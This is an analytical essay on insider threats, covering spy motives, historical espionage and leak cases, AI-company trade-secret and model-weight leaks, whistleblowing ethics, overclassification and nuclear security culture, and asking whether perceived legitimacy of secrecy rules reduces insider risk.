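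Money was the main motive for 44% of those who began committing espionage before 1980, 63% of those who began in the 1980s and 37% of those who began later. The share motivated by divided loyalties rose from 18% in the 1980s to 35% afterwards. Herbig attributes the rise partly to easier travel and communication, and to more people with foreign ties holding sensitive jobs. The rise also reflects a wider definition of espionage, as the authorities increasingly included leaks, illegal exports and trade-secret theft. Traditional spying for a foreign government fell from 95% of cases in the 1980s to 78% of later ones.

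Motives also became more mixed. Of the 67 people who began in 1990 or later, 45 had more than one. Counting minor motives as well, money played a part for 37 of them (55%), disgruntlement for 20 (30%) and recognition for 18 (27%). Before 1980, only two people out of 68 had wanted recognition. (Herbig's summary gives 28% for money in the latest group, but that is a percentage of all 134 recorded motives, not of people.)

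Across all three periods, disgruntlement was the main motive for 27 people (13%) and played some part for 59 (28%). If perfectly fair employers had prevented every grievance, and everyone with even a slight grievance had then stayed loyal, 28% of the cases would have been prevented. This estimate is generous because many of those people also wanted money or supported another country.

Legitimacy might also restrain people who have no grievance. Herbig lists five things that espionage requires: an opportunity, the idea of doing it, a motive, a lack of internal constraints and ineffective external constraints. Perceived legitimacy is an internal constraint, so an employee with heavy debts may have a motive to sell a secret and still feel bound not to. Data on motives can't show how often this happens, because people who were restrained in this way aren't in the database.

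The case of Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, shows how such a constraint can fail. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman secretly working for a Chinese official, befriended him, paid for his gambling trips to Las Vegas and suggested he might become a partner in a consulting firm. Kuo also pretended that the information was for Taiwan. An FBI camera hidden in a rental car recorded Bergersen saying he feared he would go to jail if anyone found out he had shared a classified report. Kuo promised only to take notes from it and put a bundle of cash in Bergersen's shirt pocket.

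Bergersen knew the rule, took it seriously and feared the punishment, but he handed over the report anyway. Kuo had given him neutralisations, or justifications for breaking the rule. A similar approach could work on an AI engineer who is thinking of leaving to start a company.

However, 60% of the spies in the latest group volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 60% of the others, or about 24% of the whole group, and family or friends recruited the rest. The share of volunteers mildly supports the claim about legitimacy, because an employer might have influenced their decision to spy.

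### The spies nobody caught

Herbig's coders worked mainly from newspapers, books and other open sources, and had to judge which motive came first. For some spies, the only evidence was what they said after their arrest, when people tend to describe their motives favorably, and a complaint about a cruel boss sounds better than greed.

The database also contains only people whose spying came to light, and an angry employee who argues with managers probably attracts more attention than a calm professional working for a foreign state. Suppose that investigators catch half of the people who spy mainly from disgruntlement but only a fifth of those who spy from divided loyalties. The 10 and 24 people in the latest group would then represent 20 and 120 actual spies:

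10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 and 24 ÷ 0.2 = 120

Disgruntled spies would make up 14% of those two types, not the 29% in the database. The detection rates are invented, but the database seems likely to overstate the share of disgruntled spies, which would make fair treatment look more useful against spying than it is.

Case histories also have a second bias, which works in the opposite direction. They include cases where perceived legitimacy failed to stop an insider but hardly any where it succeeded, because nobody records the resentful engineer who got a fair hearing and dropped the idea of revenge. The same is true of every control that works by deterring people.

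### The critical path

A motive does not explain why one indebted or angry employee becomes a spy while thousands of others don't. In the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, described four kinds of factor that tend to build up in roughly this order:

1. **Predisposition.** The employee brings a vulnerability to the job, such as heavy drinking, poor judgement, a history of breaking rules or ties to a hostile group.
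2. **Stressor.** Something puts the employee under pressure, such as debt, a bereavement or a bad performance review.
3. **Concerning behaviour.** The employee starts to break rules, quarrel with colleagues, travel without reporting it or behave oddly in some other visible way.
4. **Poor organisational response.** Managers ignore the behaviour, misunderstand it or react so harshly that they make things worse.

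Fair treatment can do little about predispositions. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had difficulties with alcohol. An employer can look for such problems when hiring, and Gekker and colleagues list vetting for access to sensitive AI capabilities among their priorities. But only a small minority of people with these predispositions ever do harm.

Not all stressors come from the employer. Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian employee, did most of his spying during three years in which his mother had died and his wife was dying of cancer, which no access policy could have prevented. But another study found that 92% of insiders who gave a foreign government secret or controlled information had first experienced at least one negative event at work. This would be stronger evidence for treating staff well if there were a matching figure for loyal employees, most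 of whom have probably also had a poor review or a quarrel at some point.

Colleagues matter most once the behaviour becomes visible. In a study of insider attacks on computer systems in finance, other people had specific information about the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases, and 64% of those people were co-workers. If those percentages can be multiplied, a co-worker knew something specific in about a fifth of the attacks:

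0.31 × 0.64 ≈ 0.20

Shaw and Sellers give three reasons why co-workers keep quiet about a colleague: they don't want to ruin the person's career, they fear retaliation, or they think management favours the person. All three are beliefs about how fairly the organisation will act on a report. Staff have fewer reasons to stay silent if a company investigates discreetly, protects whoever reports and treats favourites like everybody else. The company would benefit from this even if the insider didn't care about fairness.

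Managers can also provoke the attack they are trying to prevent. One company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company, and after he was caught he blamed security staff for treating him rudely and humiliating him. In another study that Shaw and Sellers cite, dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of sabotage incidents against critical computer systems. Dismissal may not have caused all of these incidents, because companies tend to dismiss people who are already behaving badly. But the finding is still a reason to remove dismissed employees' access promptly and to treat them decently while doing so.

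The model is much better at explaining a case afterwards than at predicting one. Shaw and Sellers concede that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established", and simple arithmetic shows why. Take a company with 2,000 employees, two of whom will become harmful insiders. Suppose that 80% of harmful insiders show some concerning behaviour beforehand, and so do 10% of everyone else:

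- harmful insiders who show it: 2 × 0.8 = 1.6
- other employees who show it: 1,998 × 0.1 ≈ 200

Fewer than one in a hundred of the employees who look worrying are dangerous. If the company interrogates all of them, it will insult about 200 innocent people and discourage their colleagues from reporting anyone else. A quiet conversation and an offer of help would be better for most of the employees who look worrying.

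### Ames, Hanssen and Teixeira

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He had debts and wanted $50,000 to pay them off, but he later gave Herbig's sources a more revealing explanation of why the money mattered to him: "It said Rick Ames was not a failure." He also had a severe drinking problem and a long record of alcohol-related violations.

A fairer or better-explained secrecy rule would hardly have changed Ames's mind, since he was getting both money and self-respect from breaking it. One colleague was willing to report him and told investigators in 1989 that he was living beyond his means, but the CIA was slow to follow this up. Ames also passed polygraph tests, which record pulse, breathing and sweating during questioning, in 1986 and 1991. The results helped to keep suspicion off him until his arrest in 1994.

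Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow, with breaks, from 1979 until the FBI arrested him in 2001. He did it partly for money, but a psychiatrist who interviewed him and two other spies thought that the deeper motive in such cases was usually an intolerable sense of failure. Hanssen also said that police corruption in two generations of his family had "really lowered the bar" for him. As an FBI counterintelligence specialist, he knew why the secrecy rules existed, so explaining them further would probably have achieved little.

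Hanssen's colleagues had better chances to stop him. He once broke into a supervisor's computer and took sensitive material, then claimed he was demonstrating weak security. They believed him, presumably because he was one of them. An agency that applied its rules to trusted experts as strictly as to new recruits might have investigated further. Such consistency is part of procedural justice, but here it might have helped expose a spy rather than persuade him to follow the rules.

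Jack Teixeira, a young computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents to a small group of online friends, apparently to impress them rather than for money or revenge. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year prison sentence. Seeing the rules as more legitimate might have restrained him a little, but he knew he was breaking them, and his friends' admiration was immediate.

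Teixeira's supervisors had caught him taking notes on classified material and looking at intelligence that his job did not require, and had told him to stop. The Air Force's inspector general found in 2023 that some of them deliberately did not report everything they knew, partly because they feared that security officials would overreact. This is some of the clearest evidence that the perceived legitimacy of security rules can affect insider risk by changing what colleagues report. Fairer procedures might well have ended the leak months earlier, whatever Teixeira himself thought of them.

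### Three cases at AI companies

Insider cases at AI developers are fewer, more recent and often unproven. Linwei Ding's case is the exception, because his trial produced a detailed public account. According to the Justice Department, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of Google's confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents covered specialised chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training AI.

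During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) describes how he pitched his product on a stage in Beijing in November 2023, while still working at Google, hoping to become a successful entrepreneur.

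Prosecutors argued that Ding acted out of ambition. One told the jury that he "wanted more from himself than what his knowledge and experience could get him", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The prosecutor was arguing a case, but the description fits what Ding did. The judge threw out the espionage counts because the government had not proved that he knew or intended that the Chinese state would benefit. Besides his prison term of almost a year for the thefts, Ding received two years of supervised release and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller reports. He has since appealed, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

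The defence also pointed out that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the documents at issue, and that some carried no confidentiality notice. "No one seemed to know what the system was," Ding's lawyer said of the labels. At the start of the trial, another of his lawyers had argued that prosecutors and Google were turning workplace rules into criminal law. She said Ding might have been a bad employee, but that was not a crime.

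The jury still found that Ding had stolen trade secrets, but the argument bears on legitimacy because staff will struggle to take secrecy seriously when almost everyone can read the secret. Clearer labels and a shorter access list might have deprived Ding of an excuse, but they probably would not have changed his plans. He copied the documents into a notes app and uploaded them as PDFs, which looks more like concealment than a misunderstanding of the rules.

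A colleague's respect for the badge rule might have made more difference. Prosecutors alleged in the original indictment that another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google office in December 2023 to make it look as if he was there, when he was in China. People do small favours like this without imagining they are helping a thief. Somebody who understood the rule and felt bound by it might have refused, or at least asked what the favour was for. But most of the copying had happened long before then.

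The dispute between xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and its former engineer Xuechen Li is much less clear. xAI sued him in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI shares. In September a federal judge temporarily restricted his work on generative AI for competitors. Such an order protects the company while a case proceeds and does not establish that the allegations are true.

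Li's motive is unknown. If xAI's account is right, the company had already made him rich, so treating him more generously seems unlikely to have stopped him. Telling him clearly what he could take with him might have helped if he had only been careless with his own work, but xAI alleges that he tried to hide what he did. His colleagues may have seen nothing unusual, since engineers often download files and change jobs. Promptly limiting access when an employee sells their shares and resigns looks more useful here than explaining the rules better.

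*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) cites press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sabotaged model training by manipulating code. ByteDance said in 2024 that it had dismissed the intern for malicious interference, and it later sued the intern for damages. It also said that online accounts had exaggerated the harm.

The intern was rumoured at the time to have acted out of resentment over how the company allocated computing power, but the motive is unconfirmed. If the rumours were right, fair procedure had a better chance of changing the insider's choice here than in the other AI cases. Researchers need computing power to do their work, and a manager who explains how it is allocated and hears complaints removes an obvious grievance. If the rumours were wrong, fairer allocation would have achieved nothing, and the case shows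 only that even an intern can have enough access to do damage.

### LLaMA and Miqu

The two best-known leaks of model weights probably involved people who disagreed with the restrictions or did not take them seriously. Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous online forum. The leaker's identity and motive are unknown, but they may have believed that AI models should be free to all, wanted the forum's approval or enjoyed making mischief.

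In January 2024 an anonymous user published a model under the name "Miqu". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said it was an older Mistral model leaked by an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The company's description suggests the leaker acted more from enthusiasm than from greed or spite, but it is not the leaker's own account.

Seeing the rule as legitimate could plausibly change the mind of someone like this. Many AI researchers share models freely and may regard a restriction on sharing as a formality, particularly when the developer gives the file to many people. If Meta or Mistral had persuaded recipients that there was a good reason for the limit, more of them might have felt bound by it. But both companies relied partly on people they did not employ, and how they treated their own staff would have had little effect on a stranger at a university or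 a customer's office.

Persuading most recipients isn't enough either, because it takes only one of them to publish the file. If N people hold it and each has a chance p of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

| People who hold the file | Chance that each leaks it | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.15% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 26% |

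With these invented figures, halving each person's willingness to leak still leaves a leak more likely than not. Cutting the number of people with access to the file to a tenth reduces the risk far more, even if nobody's attitude changes. For weights, legitimacy is therefore a poor substitute for a short access list, even where it is most likely to change the leaker's mind.

### Whom legitimacy can influence

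The cases suggest different answers for different kinds of insider:

| Insider | The insider's own choice | Colleagues' willingness to report or refuse help |
|---|---|---|
| Aggrieved employee | Fair treatment may prevent or settle the grievance | Strong influence, as grievances are often visible |
| Enthusiast who shares too freely | A convincing reason may make the limit feel binding | Weak if friends share the enthusiasm |
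| Status-seeker such as Teixeira | Slight influence | Strong influence |
| Ambitious employee such as Ding | Slight influence, by removing excuses | Some influence if colleagues see the side business |
| Person in debt or under threat | Some influence if it feels safe to ask for help | Some influence |
| Committed agent of a foreign state | None | Some influence if the agent behaves oddly |
| Disciplined agent who behaves normally | None | None |

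People in debt or under threat are easy to overlook in this group. An engineer whose relatives abroad are being threatened may not want to betray the company, but has to decide whether to tell the security team. People in either position are much more likely to do so if they expect sympathy and discretion than if they expect to lose their access and then their job. Coercion was the main motive for only five people in Herbig's database, all of whom began spying before 1980, but employees who sought help in time would not appear in it.

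Better American secrecy rules would not have changed the loyalties of committed agents such as Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers, who spied for Cuba for three decades without pay because they believed in its revolution. Divided loyalties have become more common since 1990, but treating everyone with ties to a particular country as a suspect would be a moral and practical mistake. Nearly all of those people are loyal, and they may be the first to recognise and report an approach from a foreign service, provided that reporting it doesn't bring suspicion on them.

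The perceived legitimacy of security rules is therefore unlikely to change the minds of insiders who cause serious loss. Ames and Hanssen did enormous damage, and neither seems to have been open to persuasion. Legitimacy could more plausibly influence such insiders through the people around them.

The illustrative breach model gives an idea of the difference. In the version where foreign agents caused 0.019 of the 0.02 expected weight breaches a year, winning over every ordinary employee prevented only the other 0.001, or 5%. Now suppose instead that legitimacy makes colleagues more willing to speak up, and that their reports stop one in ten of the agents' otherwise successful thefts:

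0.019 × 0.9 + 0.001 = 0.0181

Expected breaches fall by 9.5%, nearly twice as much, although the rules haven't changed any thief's mind. One in ten may be optimistic for well-trained agents, who avoid doing anything their colleagues might report.

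## Insiders who disclose on principle, and the effect of excessive secrecy

A principled discloser is an insider who breaks a secrecy rule because they judge that the rule, or what it conceals, is wrong. Higher pay or a politer security team would not remove that reason. Spies such as Ames and Hanssen had other motives, and the legitimacy of secrecy rules was at most a weak restraint on them. Cases of principled disclosure support the claim that protection depends on legitimacy, but less strongly than one might expect, because a person can act on principle and still give away something that nearly everyone else would want kept secret.

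### Who receives the secret

The harm a disclosure does depends heavily on who receives it, even if the discloser is equally sincere in each case. An inspector general or a congressional committee can usually handle secrets, so the information stays protected while someone with authority investigates. A newspaper may tell everyone, including adversaries, though its editors can leave out whatever they think is too dangerous. A foreign state that receives a secret privately gains an advantage, and the public learns nothing.

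American law draws a similar line. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), people are whistleblowers if they take evidence of illegality to law enforcement or oversight officials, but not if they reveal classified information publicly. Their legal status does not determine whether they were right to disclose.

### Ellsberg and Manning

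Daniel Ellsberg was an analyst at RAND, which much later studied how to secure model weights. He had worked on a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam, which the Federal Judicial Center's *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (2019) describes as a 47-volume study for the Secretary of Defense. According to Teaching American History's *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the study's 7,000 pages revealed that American leaders had misled the country about the war.

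Ellsberg photocopied the study and first took it to members of Congress, including Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. When none of them would release it, he gave most of it to the New York Times, which began publishing in June 1971. He held back the volumes on peace negotiations to avoid disrupting them. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, but a judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct, including a break-in at his psychiatrist's office.

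Chelsea Manning disclosed far more and had read much less of what she disclosed. In 2010 she gave hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. They included about 250,000 diplomatic cables and a video of an American helicopter crew killing civilians in Baghdad. She said at her court-martial that she wanted to start a public debate about the wars. By her own account, an officer had earlier dismissed her objection to helping Iraqi police detain people for printing a critique of government corruption. She was sentenced to 35 years in 2013 and served about seven, because President Obama commuted her sentence.

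Reading all 250,000 cables at one minute each would take about 4,200 hours, or two years of full-time work, so Manning can't have judged most of them individually. An employer could perhaps have satisfied her about what she had seen, such as the detentions, by taking her complaint seriously, but it is less clear what would have satisfied her about the rest.

### Snowden and the internal channels

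Edward Snowden, who gave journalists a huge collection of National Security Agency (NSA) documents in 2013, said he had tried internal channels first. According to VICE News' *Snowden Tried to Tell NSA About His Concerns*, he told the European Parliament that he had taken his concerns to "more than 10 distinct officials" and that none of them had acted. He added that whistleblower law did not protect him, because he worked for a contractor.

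The NSA searched Snowden's emails and chats and found one message that came close to a complaint. In April 2013 he had asked the agency's lawyers whether a training slide was right to imply that presidential orders rank equally with laws passed by Congress. A lawyer confirmed that an order can't override a statute and invited him to call. An investigator noted that Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists who later published the documents, said Snowden had contacted him four months before sending this email. Co-workers remembered Snowden talking about privacy and the Constitution, but none recalled him mentioning a specific NSA programme. An NSA official admitted internally that nobody could be completely certain the search had found everything.

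Each side accused the other of distorting this record. In a reply that Lawfare reproduced, Snowden complained that the NSA had denied for more than a year that any written contact with its lawyers existed. A former NSA lawyer, writing for Lawfare, thought VICE was so keen to vindicate Snowden that it told a story the documents didn't support.

The House Intelligence Committee found no evidence that Snowden had formally raised concerns about surveillance with any oversight official. It also questioned his motive. Snowden had said his breaking point was testimony to Congress in March 2013 by James Clapper, the director of national intelligence. But his mass downloads began eight months earlier, two weeks after he was reprimanded over a heated email argument about computer updates. The committee added that the vast majority of the documents he took had nothing to do with individual privacy.

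This rebuttal also has weaknesses. The House Intelligence Committee did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, to avoid disturbing a possible prosecution, and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. In published extracts from its full report, the committee acknowledged that Snowden did contact an internal oversight office, though only about his "personal difficulty understanding the safeguards" against unlawful intelligence activities.

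The committee also called Snowden a serial fabricator and gave six examples. Barton Gellman, who had received documents from Snowden, called four of them egregiously false in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is "Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods"* (2016) notes that the committee's full report contains evidence against its summary's claims about Snowden's injuries and education. The committee said the law would have protected Snowden, but the Whistleblowers Blog objects that the 1998 act the committee cited doesn't protect employees who go to Congress from retaliation.

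On this evidence, Snowden probably talked to colleagues and asked one pointed question, but never made a complaint that an official would have had to answer. That undermines his claim to have exhausted internal channels. It doesn't show that he lacked principles, because a person can act from both grievance and conscience, and most of the recent spies in Herbig's database also had more than one motive. He may have expected little from a committee that already oversaw the programmes he objected to. A reporting channel can prevent a leak only if an employee with doubts believes that using it could change something.

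### Hall and Fuchs

Theodore Hall and Klaus Fuchs, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, separately passed secrets about the bomb to the Soviet Union. Fuchs, a German communist who had fled the Nazis, began spying in Britain in 1941 and confessed in 1950. Hall was 19 when he approached the Soviets in 1944, and said decades later that he had feared an American nuclear monopoly. Codebreakers identified Hall from Soviet messages, but the US government never charged him, partly because a trial would have revealed that it could read those messages.

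Neither man acted mainly for money, and both thought they were doing right. But they gave Stalin's government the means to build a weapon, and nobody else had a chance to object. Other physicists had similar worries about the bomb and acted on them without giving away secrets. Niels Bohr, who advised the project, urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to approach the Soviets about controlling the bomb internationally, without success. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos late that year, after learning that Germany had given up on its own bomb.

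An AI engineer could reason as Hall did and conclude that no single company or country should have a very capable model to itself. Fairer access rules would not address that objection, because it is to the monopoly the rules protect. The company can try to change the engineer's mind, or make it easy to leave as Rotblat did, but it also needs controls that work on someone who remains unconvinced.

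### Does too much secrecy weaken all secrecy?

Many critics of government secrecy think officials cause leaks by classifying too much. The Nation's *The Original Sin Is We Classify Too Much*, for example, argues that tighter handling rules and harsher penalties are the wrong response to mishandled secrets.

The best-known version of this argument comes from the case over Ellsberg's leak, in which the U.S. Supreme Court (1971) refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the study. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a concurring opinion that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified". He argued that cynical or careless people then disregard the system, and others manipulate it to protect or promote themselves. He thought a government that wants to keep secrets should disclose as much as possible, because secrecy depends on credibility.

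People who quote Stewart tend to leave out how tentative he was. He introduced the passage with "I should suppose" and offered no evidence for it. He also believed that the executive branch, not the courts, had to decide what to keep secret, and he was convinced that the government was right about some of the documents in the case.

In 1997 a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan proposed reforms in line with Stewart's remark. About three million people in government and industry could classify information at the time, and they created an estimated 3.6 million new secrets in 1995. The Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* concludes that officials can protect secrets more effectively "if secrecy is reduced overall". It proposes a law under which officials would weigh the public benefit of disclosure, leave information unclassified if they had significant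 doubts, and let most secrets expire after ten years. Elsewhere in its report, the commission argues that more secrecy makes leaks more likely.

#### How much officials overclassify

Few people who know the classification system deny that it classifies too much, but their estimates of the excess vary widely. Tom Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, recalled in testimony that administrators of the system had told the Moynihan Commission the excess was 5 to 10% (National Security Archive, 2016). A former official on President Reagan's National Security Council put it at 90%. By these estimates, between about 180,000 and 3.2 million of the 3.6 million new secrets of 1995 were unnecessary.

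Erwin Griswold argued the government's side in the Pentagon Papers case. In 1989 he wrote of "massive overclassification" and said that classifiers worried mainly about embarrassment, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

Inspections give firmer but narrower evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Basic Failures Abound in Classification Program* reports that federal inspectors questioned whether classification was appropriate in over 25% of the more than 1,000 documents they examined for fiscal 2008. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) gives an error rate of 34% among 161 classified documents. The most frequent error was a missing list of sources, so this rate doesn't measure overclassification. More importantly, the inspectors found faults in eight of the nine guides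 that tell officials what to classify. At one agency, none of the employees they interviewed knew the guide existed.

#### Whether overclassification causes leaks

The argument depends on four claims: that officials classify too much, that staff notice, that staff then lose respect for the classification label, and that they then leak things that deserve protection. The evidence for each claim is weaker than for the one before it.

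There is some evidence that excessive secrecy weakens respect for classification. The Moynihan Commission quoted a finding, then more than forty years old, that the mass of classified papers had produced "a casual attitude toward classified information" in many people. The commission also argued that excessive secrecy encourages leaks, but it gave no data. Most of the leaks it described were attempts to influence policy disputes, often by senior officials of unquestioned loyalty, who might leak just as much if the government had half as many secrets.

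The commission's own report suggests two other reasons why secrecy and leaks might rise together. As the system grows, more people have to share the secrets, which makes a leak more likely whether or not they think the classification is justified. Leaks could also increase secrecy, because officials may classify more to compensate when punishment for leaks looks ineffective.

Sagar (2013) argues that leaks persist because legal and technological limits and political pressure have made the executive branch unable and unwilling to stop them. This explanation does not refer to overclassification.

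If overclassification drove leaks, leaks should become rarer when officials classify less. Agencies counted 258,633 new secrets in 2005 and 53,425 in 2015, a fall of 79% (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). Manning and Snowden made their disclosures during that decade, which seems to be evidence against the theory.

It is a poor test, however, because the counts were rough estimates and two people are too few to show a trend. The figures also leave out most of what staff see. *ISOO Reports Nine Percent Drop* (Aftergood, 2006) gives a total of 14.2 million classification decisions for fiscal 2005, including those that carry an existing secret into a new document. New secrets were under 2% of that total (258,633 ÷ 14,200,000 ≈ 0.018), so an employee might not have noticed even a steep fall in new secrets.

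Insiders who leaked on principle provide little support for the theory that excessive secrecy encourages leaks. Ellsberg objected to deception about a war, and Snowden to mass surveillance. Neither leaked because too many routine documents were classified, and a much smaller secrecy system that still concealed the deception or the surveillance would presumably have provoked them just as much.

Recent official reports also emphasise other harms. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) criticises overclassification because it slows intelligence sharing, and links greater transparency to public trust. The claim about leaks is now mainly an assertion by experienced people. For instance, a former member of the Moynihan Commission wrote for the Center for American Progress Action Fund that excessive secrecy damages the system's credibility,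 "encouraging leaks".

The argument is more convincing for careless disclosures than for deliberate ones. If 90% of secret labels are unnecessary, a labelled document has only a one-in-ten chance of needing protection, compared with nine in ten if 10% are unnecessary. An AI researcher whose employer marks everything confidential can't use the label to work out which facts to avoid at a conference dinner. They might talk too freely even if they fully accept the company's right to secrecy.

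### When a breach is justified

In the 1980s the American philosopher Richard De George set out conditions for going public that still shape the debate. He argued that an employee may do so if the organisation threatens serious harm to the public and the employee has told a superior, then tried every internal channel up to the board. He thought going public became a duty only if the employee also had convincing documents and good reason to expect that disclosure would help. A further condition, particularly for state secrets, is that the employee should reveal only what is needed to expose the wrong.

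The well-known cases meet these conditions unevenly:

| Discloser | Serious harm | Internal or official channels | Minimal disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg | Yes, deception about a war | Tried members of Congress | Partly; held back the negotiation volumes |
| Manning | Yes for some files, doubtful for most | One rebuffed complaint, by her account | No |
| Snowden | Yes for some programmes | Little evidence of a formal complaint | Disputed; took a vast number of files but let journalists select |
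| Hall and Fuchs | A fear about the future | None | No |

Snowden's argument about harm grew stronger in 2015, when a federal appeals court ruled that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records went beyond what Congress had authorised. But the ruling covered only that programme and would not justify taking unrelated military files.

De George's conditions can be too strict. An employee who has to go through every internal channel may alert the people responsible for the harm, who can then remove the evidence or the employee's access to it. An organisation can also easily dismiss a minimal disclosure of, say, three pages as out of context.

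At an AI company, minimal disclosure would often mean revealing that a danger exists but not how to exploit it. Suppose a developer hides a test in which its model gave real help with a biological weapon. An engineer could tell a regulator that the model failed the test, which would let someone deal with the danger. The engineer would not need to publish the prompts that got past the model's safeguards, since those would mostly help attackers.

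#### Who gets to decide

Critics reply that no organisation can let each employee decide which secrets to keep. They need not assume that employees are dishonest or foolish. Suppose that 2,000 people know a secret that really should stay secret, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sincerely concluding otherwise. If they judge independently and act alone, the chance that at least one of them discloses it is:

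1 − 0.999^2,000 ≈ 86%

Philosophers use the term "unilateralist's curse" for situations where anyone in a large group can act alone, so the outcome depends on whoever makes the biggest mistake, however sensible the others are. Hall made this kind of decision, and nobody could reverse it.

The objection is decisive against a general right to disclose whatever one thinks the public should know, but less convincing against a narrow exception for serious wrongdoing. Without that exception, the decision stays with managers, who are not neutral either, since they may have caused the harm and would suffer from its exposure.

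An independent body can reduce both problems. If all 2,000 employees take their doubts to the same reviewer and accept its decision, and the reviewer wrongly approves disclosure one time in twenty, the chance of a mistaken disclosure falls to about 4% (0.86 × 0.05). Rejecting every request would lower the chance further, but it would also keep all wrongdoing hidden. Employees have reason to accept the reviewer's decisions only if it sometimes rules against the organisation.

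### When staff accept a rule that doesn't deserve it

Dozens of people worked on the Vietnam study, and Ellsberg was the one who gave it to the press. Some of the others may have feared prison, but many presumably believed the government was entitled to their silence. If so, many of them saw the secrecy rule as legitimate even as it helped keep voters from learning that their leaders had misled them.

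People can sincerely accept such a rule for understandable reasons. Most of the secrets they handle may be proper, so they give the rest the benefit of the doubt. Compartmentation may keep any one of them from seeing enough to recognise the wrongdoing. Those who object are more likely to leave, so after a few years the remaining staff agree with one another more than a random group of citizens would. At an AI company, staff may also own shares that would lose value if the wrongdoing became public.

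Their agreement can't make the rule deserve obedience, because most of the people it harms are outside the organisation and don't know the rule exists. The Moynihan Commission described secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know. It quoted a 1993 example from Senator John Kerry. After a Senate committee reviewed thousands of classified documents about missing soldiers and prisoners of war, Kerry thought that at most a couple of hundred pages still mattered for security. He said that classification more often hid "negative political information".

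Asking what outsiders would support is a way to judge secrecy rules as well as staff complaints, because a company can describe a rule in general terms without revealing the secret it protects. An AI company could openly defend a ban on publishing methods that defeat its safeguards, but not a rule that hides safeguard failures from regulators to avoid delaying a launch, even if every employee had willingly agreed to it.

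## What nuclear security culture shows

Nuclear organisations have protected dangerous materials and secrets since the 1940s, backed by armed guards and criminal law. Many also treat staff attitudes as a security control that needs checking and upkeep, like a fence or an alarm. Their history is good evidence that rules become less effective when the people who apply them stop taking them seriously, but much weaker evidence that attitudes protect a site better than physical barriers do.

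### From Chernobyl to a binding principle

After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that plants needed a "safety culture" as well as formal procedures. The IAEA's 2008 guide, *NSS No. 7 Nuclear Security Culture*, traces the later idea of security culture to a group of experts who met in June 2000 to discuss the treaty on protecting nuclear material. The experts endorsed a list of principles that included security culture. The treaty's members added the list to the treaty in a 2005 amendment, which became binding on them in 2016.

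*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a Russian institute that Bunn visited in the mid-2000s. Anyone leaving its uranium vault had to pass two radiation detectors, a sensitive American one and a less sensitive Russian one. Work in the building next door set off the American detector every Thursday, so staff switched it off on those days. All the insiders knew this, so any of them could have planned a theft for a Thursday.

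The 2008 guide concludes that nuclear security "stands or falls because of the people involved and their leaders". It also distinguishes safety culture, in which people are expected to share information openly, from security culture, in which they are expected to share it only with those who need to know. An AI researcher who discovers that a model is dangerous could feel bound by both expectations.

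### The IAEA model

The IAEA adapted its model from the psychologist Edgar Schein, who thought that an organisation's culture has three layers. The deepest consists of assumptions that people rarely discuss. Above it are the values that leaders profess, and on the surface are "artefacts", meaning whatever an outsider can observe. The IAEA split the surface layer into three parts:

| Schein's layer | The IAEA's version | Example |
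|---|---|---|
| Underlying assumptions | Beliefs and attitudes | A guard believes that a colleague really might steal uranium |
| Professed values | Principles, such as responsibility and learning | The director promises to put security before production |
| Artefacts | Management systems | The site keeps a list of who may enter the vault |
| Artefacts | Leadership behaviour | The director queues for the same search as everyone else |
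| Artefacts | Personnel behaviour | A technician reports a door that someone has propped open |

Nuclear security culture depends on staff believing that a credible threat exists and that nuclear security is important. The IAEA expects even good systems to degrade if staff don't hold these beliefs.

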